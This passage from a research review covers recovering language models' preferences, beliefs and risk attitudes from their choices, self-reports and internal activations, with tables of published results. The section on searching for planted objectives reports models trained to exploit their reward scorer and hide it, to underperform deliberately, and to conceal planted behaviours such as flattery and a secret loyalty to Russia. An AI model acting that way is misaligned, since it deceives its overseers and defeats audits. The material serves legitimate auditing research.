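| Access | The model's answers | Its activations | Its activations, with the ability to change them |
| Labels | None, but assumptions about utility and goals | Choices, reports or known answers for probes, and names for features | A probe, a feature or two contrasting sets of examples |
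| Sensitivity to prompts | Often high | Also high in some cases | Varies between models and tasks |
| Evidence about causes | Whether a change in the prompt changes the choice | None on its own | Whether a change in the activations changes the choice |

Access is the main practical limit, because only the companies that own proprietary models can use these methods on them. The studies here mostly used models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the best systems. Logits, which Buchanan and Foster treat as a measure of preference, are easier for outsiders to get than activations, since some companies reveal token probabilities but not activations.

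Readings of a model's internals still depend on the prompt. When Lee and colleagues let Gemma set its own goal for the slot machine, the share of variation in betting aggression that they could explain rose from 6% to 15%. The evil persona reversed the preference probe's scores. A model may have different preferences in different contexts, and a readout that changes with those preferences is working correctly, but each reading applies only to the context in which it was taken.

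Researchers can use readouts to check a model's own explanations. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues asked Gemma which topics mattered when it judged how news would affect fourteen economic variables. They compared its answers with a measure of how much each topic's features contributed to the forecast. For four of the variables, including the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, the two were not significantly correlated. The measure has its own errors, but a plausible explanation is not enough to establish why a model made a trade.

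Steering is most useful when a model's choices fit several explanations equally well, and researchers can combine it with the methods economists already use. Suppose steering a model along a direction in its activations changes how much it stakes on an interest-rate cut. If steering also changes the model's stakes on dice with known odds, the direction probably represents caution or a general taste for betting. If it doesn't change those stakes but does change the model's bets on mortgage rates, the direction more likely represents a belief about the central bank.

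## Testing both approaches on models with known preferences

Researchers can check estimates from choices or from activations by training a known preference into a model, estimating that preference with a method that doesn't use the known value, and measuring the error.

The error can come from either the training or the estimation. Suppose researchers train a model toward a risk aversion of 0.005 and the estimate is 0.004. The estimation method may be wrong, or the training may have produced a model whose risk aversion is 0.004. A small error is easier to interpret, since two large mistakes would have to cancel out to produce such a small error.

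### Planting a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two values of β, the risk-aversion parameter in their portfolio formula. They then applied the logit-gap estimator they had used on untrained models.

| | Nearly risk-neutral model | More cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Target β | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Recovered β | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |

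Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their own standard errors from the estimate. The gaps between the estimates and the targets are tiny in practice. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, they change its value by 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points of return.

The test menus were new to the models, but their returns and standard deviations fell within the range covered in training, and the question was worded the same way. Buchanan and Foster tried other wordings only on untrained models. Before training, this same Llama model had looked almost risk neutral under one of those wordings, so the risk attitude it learned in training might also change with the wording.

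The test was also easy because training and estimation used the same utility function. During training, Buchanan and Foster adjusted the model's weights until the gap between its logits for A and B matched the gap their formula implied for the target β. The estimator then used the same formula to solve for β. For an ordinary model, nobody knows which formula is right, or whether any is.

A harder test would give a model one utility function and fit a different one to its choices. For modest gains and losses, an investor with logarithmic utility who puts everything into one portfolio behaves much like an agent with a β of 0.005. But the investor minds losing nearly everything far more than the quadratic formula implies. An estimator that assumed the formula might therefore predict the investor's ordinary choices well but badly underestimate how much the investor fears a crash.

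Accurate recovery also does not show that a model's preferences are stable. The estimator recovered the nearly risk-neutral target even with an earlier version of the training that did less to encourage consistency. But that model scored only 0.61 for treating identical portfolios alike and 0.36 for ignoring irrelevant alternatives, where 1 is perfect. Further training for consistency raised these scores to 0.99 and 0.95.

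Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained a wider range of preferences into six open-weight models, using lottery choices simulated from six utility functions. These included logarithmic utility, a risk-seeking function and one from prospect theory. With the better of two training methods, the models matched the simulated choices on 85% to 98% of new two-option lotteries. Because those choices were partly random, knowing the utility function exactly would have given 94% to almost 100% agreement. With four options, the models' agreement fell to between 71% and 94%.

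These figures measure how well the training worked, not how well anyone could recover the utility function afterwards. Two utility functions can agree on most lotteries, so a model that matches logarithmic utility on 92% of them could match a slightly less risk-averse function about as well. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the trained models differed most in their willingness to take financial risks, and much less on health, recreation and ethics. So researchers can treat a trained preference as known only for decisions like those in the training.

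### Models that describe their own preferences

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to consistently pick either the riskier or the safer option in a range of scenarios. The training examples didn't label the options as risky or safe. When later asked about their attitude to risk, the models trained on risky choices tended to call themselves risk seeking. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that this could be because the models have some access to their own tendencies, or because the training changed their self-descriptions along with their choices.

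Two later studies looked for the cause inside the models. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B on the same task and found that the fine-tuning mostly added a single direction to the model's activations, even on unrelated text. In a model trained to be safe, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained Gemma 2 9B to take risks. The trained model described itself accurately in every test answer, and adding one direction to the original model was enough to reproduce those self-descriptions.

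A single internal change can therefore affect both what a model chooses and how it describes itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence that self-description relies partly on introspection. But the direction might just make the model more likely to produce anything connected with risk, both in its choices and in its answers about itself. Asking the steered model about someone else's attitude to risk would help test this. If it called everyone risk seeking, its description of itself would be poor evidence of introspection.

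Self-reports can also miss a preference that appears only in some situations. For example, a trading agent that favored one company only during a crash might honestly describe itself as impartial. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained models to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to avoid them otherwise. The models followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples but couldn't reliably report that their behavior depended on a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also notes that self-awareness weakens when a behavior depends on a trigger. Betley and co-authors, however, had better results with triggers.

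Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report preferences in more detail. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the five attributes had random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

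The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate context windows, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table shows the correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights and the model's self-reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
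| Estimated weights and self-reports after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Estimated weights and reports by the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The regression recovered the planted weights well from the choices, though this test was easy in the same way as Buchanan and Foster's, because both the characters and the regression used a weighted sum. The self-reports were clearly more accurate than guesses, and may be somewhat more accurate than the table suggests, since the estimates they are compared with also contain errors. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported half of every weight would score just as well.

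Training in self-report also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. When the models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, the correlation between their reports and the weights estimated from their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The condos had known features, so the experiment didn't test beliefs about uncertain events or attitudes to risk. The models were also reporting how they chose for characters such as Macbeth, which may be easier than reporting their own preferences.

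### Giving a model a preference in its prompt

Researchers can also specify a preference in the prompt and check whether the model's choices reflect it. Yamin and colleagues did this with medical decisions, using the models' stated probabilities as a stand-in for their beliefs. They assumed that a model is less likely to choose an option the higher its expected cost, and found the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the model's choices. This method can identify only the ratios between these costs.

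They then compared the estimated costs with the costs the models reported they would use, and repeated the estimation after telling the models which costs to apply. The models' decisions were fairly consistent, but all four models did poorly at both describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting the costs they were given.

The second failure is hard to interpret. Suppose a user tells a model that missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving deferral aside, the model should diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it does so only when its stated probability is above 20%, the estimated ratio is four to one, and the model seems to give missed illnesses less weight than the user asked. But it may be acting on a belief of 9% whenever it reports 20%, in which case it has followed the instruction exactly and the error is in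 the stated belief.

To check whether beliefs and costs can be separated, Yamin and colleagues also gave the models accurate probabilities. They compared how much the models' decisions improved with how much a rational agent's would improve if only its beliefs changed. A large gap would suggest that the new information had also changed how the model weighed the costs. They did the same for the prompts about costs, and report that the estimated costs helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve if its costs changed. This is a more practical test of an estimate than whether it fits past choices, and researchers could apply it to trading agents.

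### Searching for a planted objective

The researchers in these experiments knew what kind of preference they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. This shows that more access can help, but not whether the weights or the data made the difference. In a later game by Jordan Taylor and co-authors, prompts alone were not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

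In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the value of access to a model's internals. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 56 models, one for each combination. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

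With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which also relied only on the target model's text, had success rates of 52% to 58%. With these tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that had the target continue a passage, write the user's next message, or finish an answer whose opening words had been chosen for it.

Five tools, including sparse autoencoders and steering, used the models' internals. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering the models toward honesty was particularly harmful. It lowered the overall success rate to 22% because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

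Tools that used the model's internals did help in some cases. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it toward AI policy. But two of the text-based tools led to success in 15 runs. For a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, none of the tools that used internals helped, but the investigator succeeded in 15 runs on one version and 14 on another by having the model write users' messages.

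These results don't show that internals contain less information, because a better investigator might get more from the same evidence. Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. For example, the autoencoder found features about programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions.

No tool gave the investigator the training data, so the benchmark can't directly measure how much access to it would help, but some of the text-based tools seem to have recovered part of it. When the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers wrote users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training conversations. Having models continue a passage worked best on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. To separate the effect of having the training data from that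 of having the weights, researchers could give some investigators only the weights, some only the data, some both and some neither.

An audit of this kind can also succeed without measuring how strong a preference is, which an economist would want to know. An investigator who finds that a model is loyal to Russia doesn't have to say how much the model would give up for Russia's benefit. If a trading agent had a planted preference for one company's shares, an auditor might discover it without being able to say whether it would cost the customer 1% or 20% of the account.

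### Estimating a belief and a risk attitude together

None of these studies plants both a belief and a risk attitude in one model and then estimates them from its bets and from its activations on the same tasks. Yamin and colleagues did part of this by training small models to keep their earlier stated probabilities and choose the higher average payoff. This training sets targets for a model's stated belief and its attitude to risk, but the risk target is always neutral, and they don't estimate either from activations.

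A fuller experiment could use the agents from the earlier example of buying claims on two outcomes. Researchers would train one model to believe that outcome 1 has a probability of two thirds and to have logarithmic utility (g = 1). They would train another to believe the probability is 80% and to be more cautious (g = 2). At equal prices, both should buy 100 of claim 1 and 50 of claim 2. If a probe could distinguish the models using their activations during these purchases, it would provide information that the bets don't.

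The researchers would need to instill the belief without training the model on bets, because otherwise they would be inferring the "known" belief from its choices. They could fine-tune the model on made-up records in which outcome 1 happens two thirds of the time, and teach the risk attitude separately, with lotteries about other events. They should also train the probe on other events with known frequencies. They could then use each method to estimate the belief and g from the same prompts, and compare the errors.

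Steering would provide a further check. Suppose the researchers steer the first model until the probe reads 80% instead of two thirds. If they have changed only its belief, it should buy 120 of claim 1 and 30 of claim 2 at equal prices. If they have instead raised its caution from g = 1 to g = 2, it should buy about 88 and 62. Any other purchases would suggest that the steering had changed something else, or that the model doesn't choose by this formula.

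The hardest case would be a model trained to match the third agent in that example, which thinks the outcomes are equally likely but values money twice as much in outcome 1, and so always buys the same claims as the first agent. If a probe correctly read the probability of outcome 1 as 50% in this model and 67% in a model trained to match the first agent, it would recover a belief that we can't infer from these bets.
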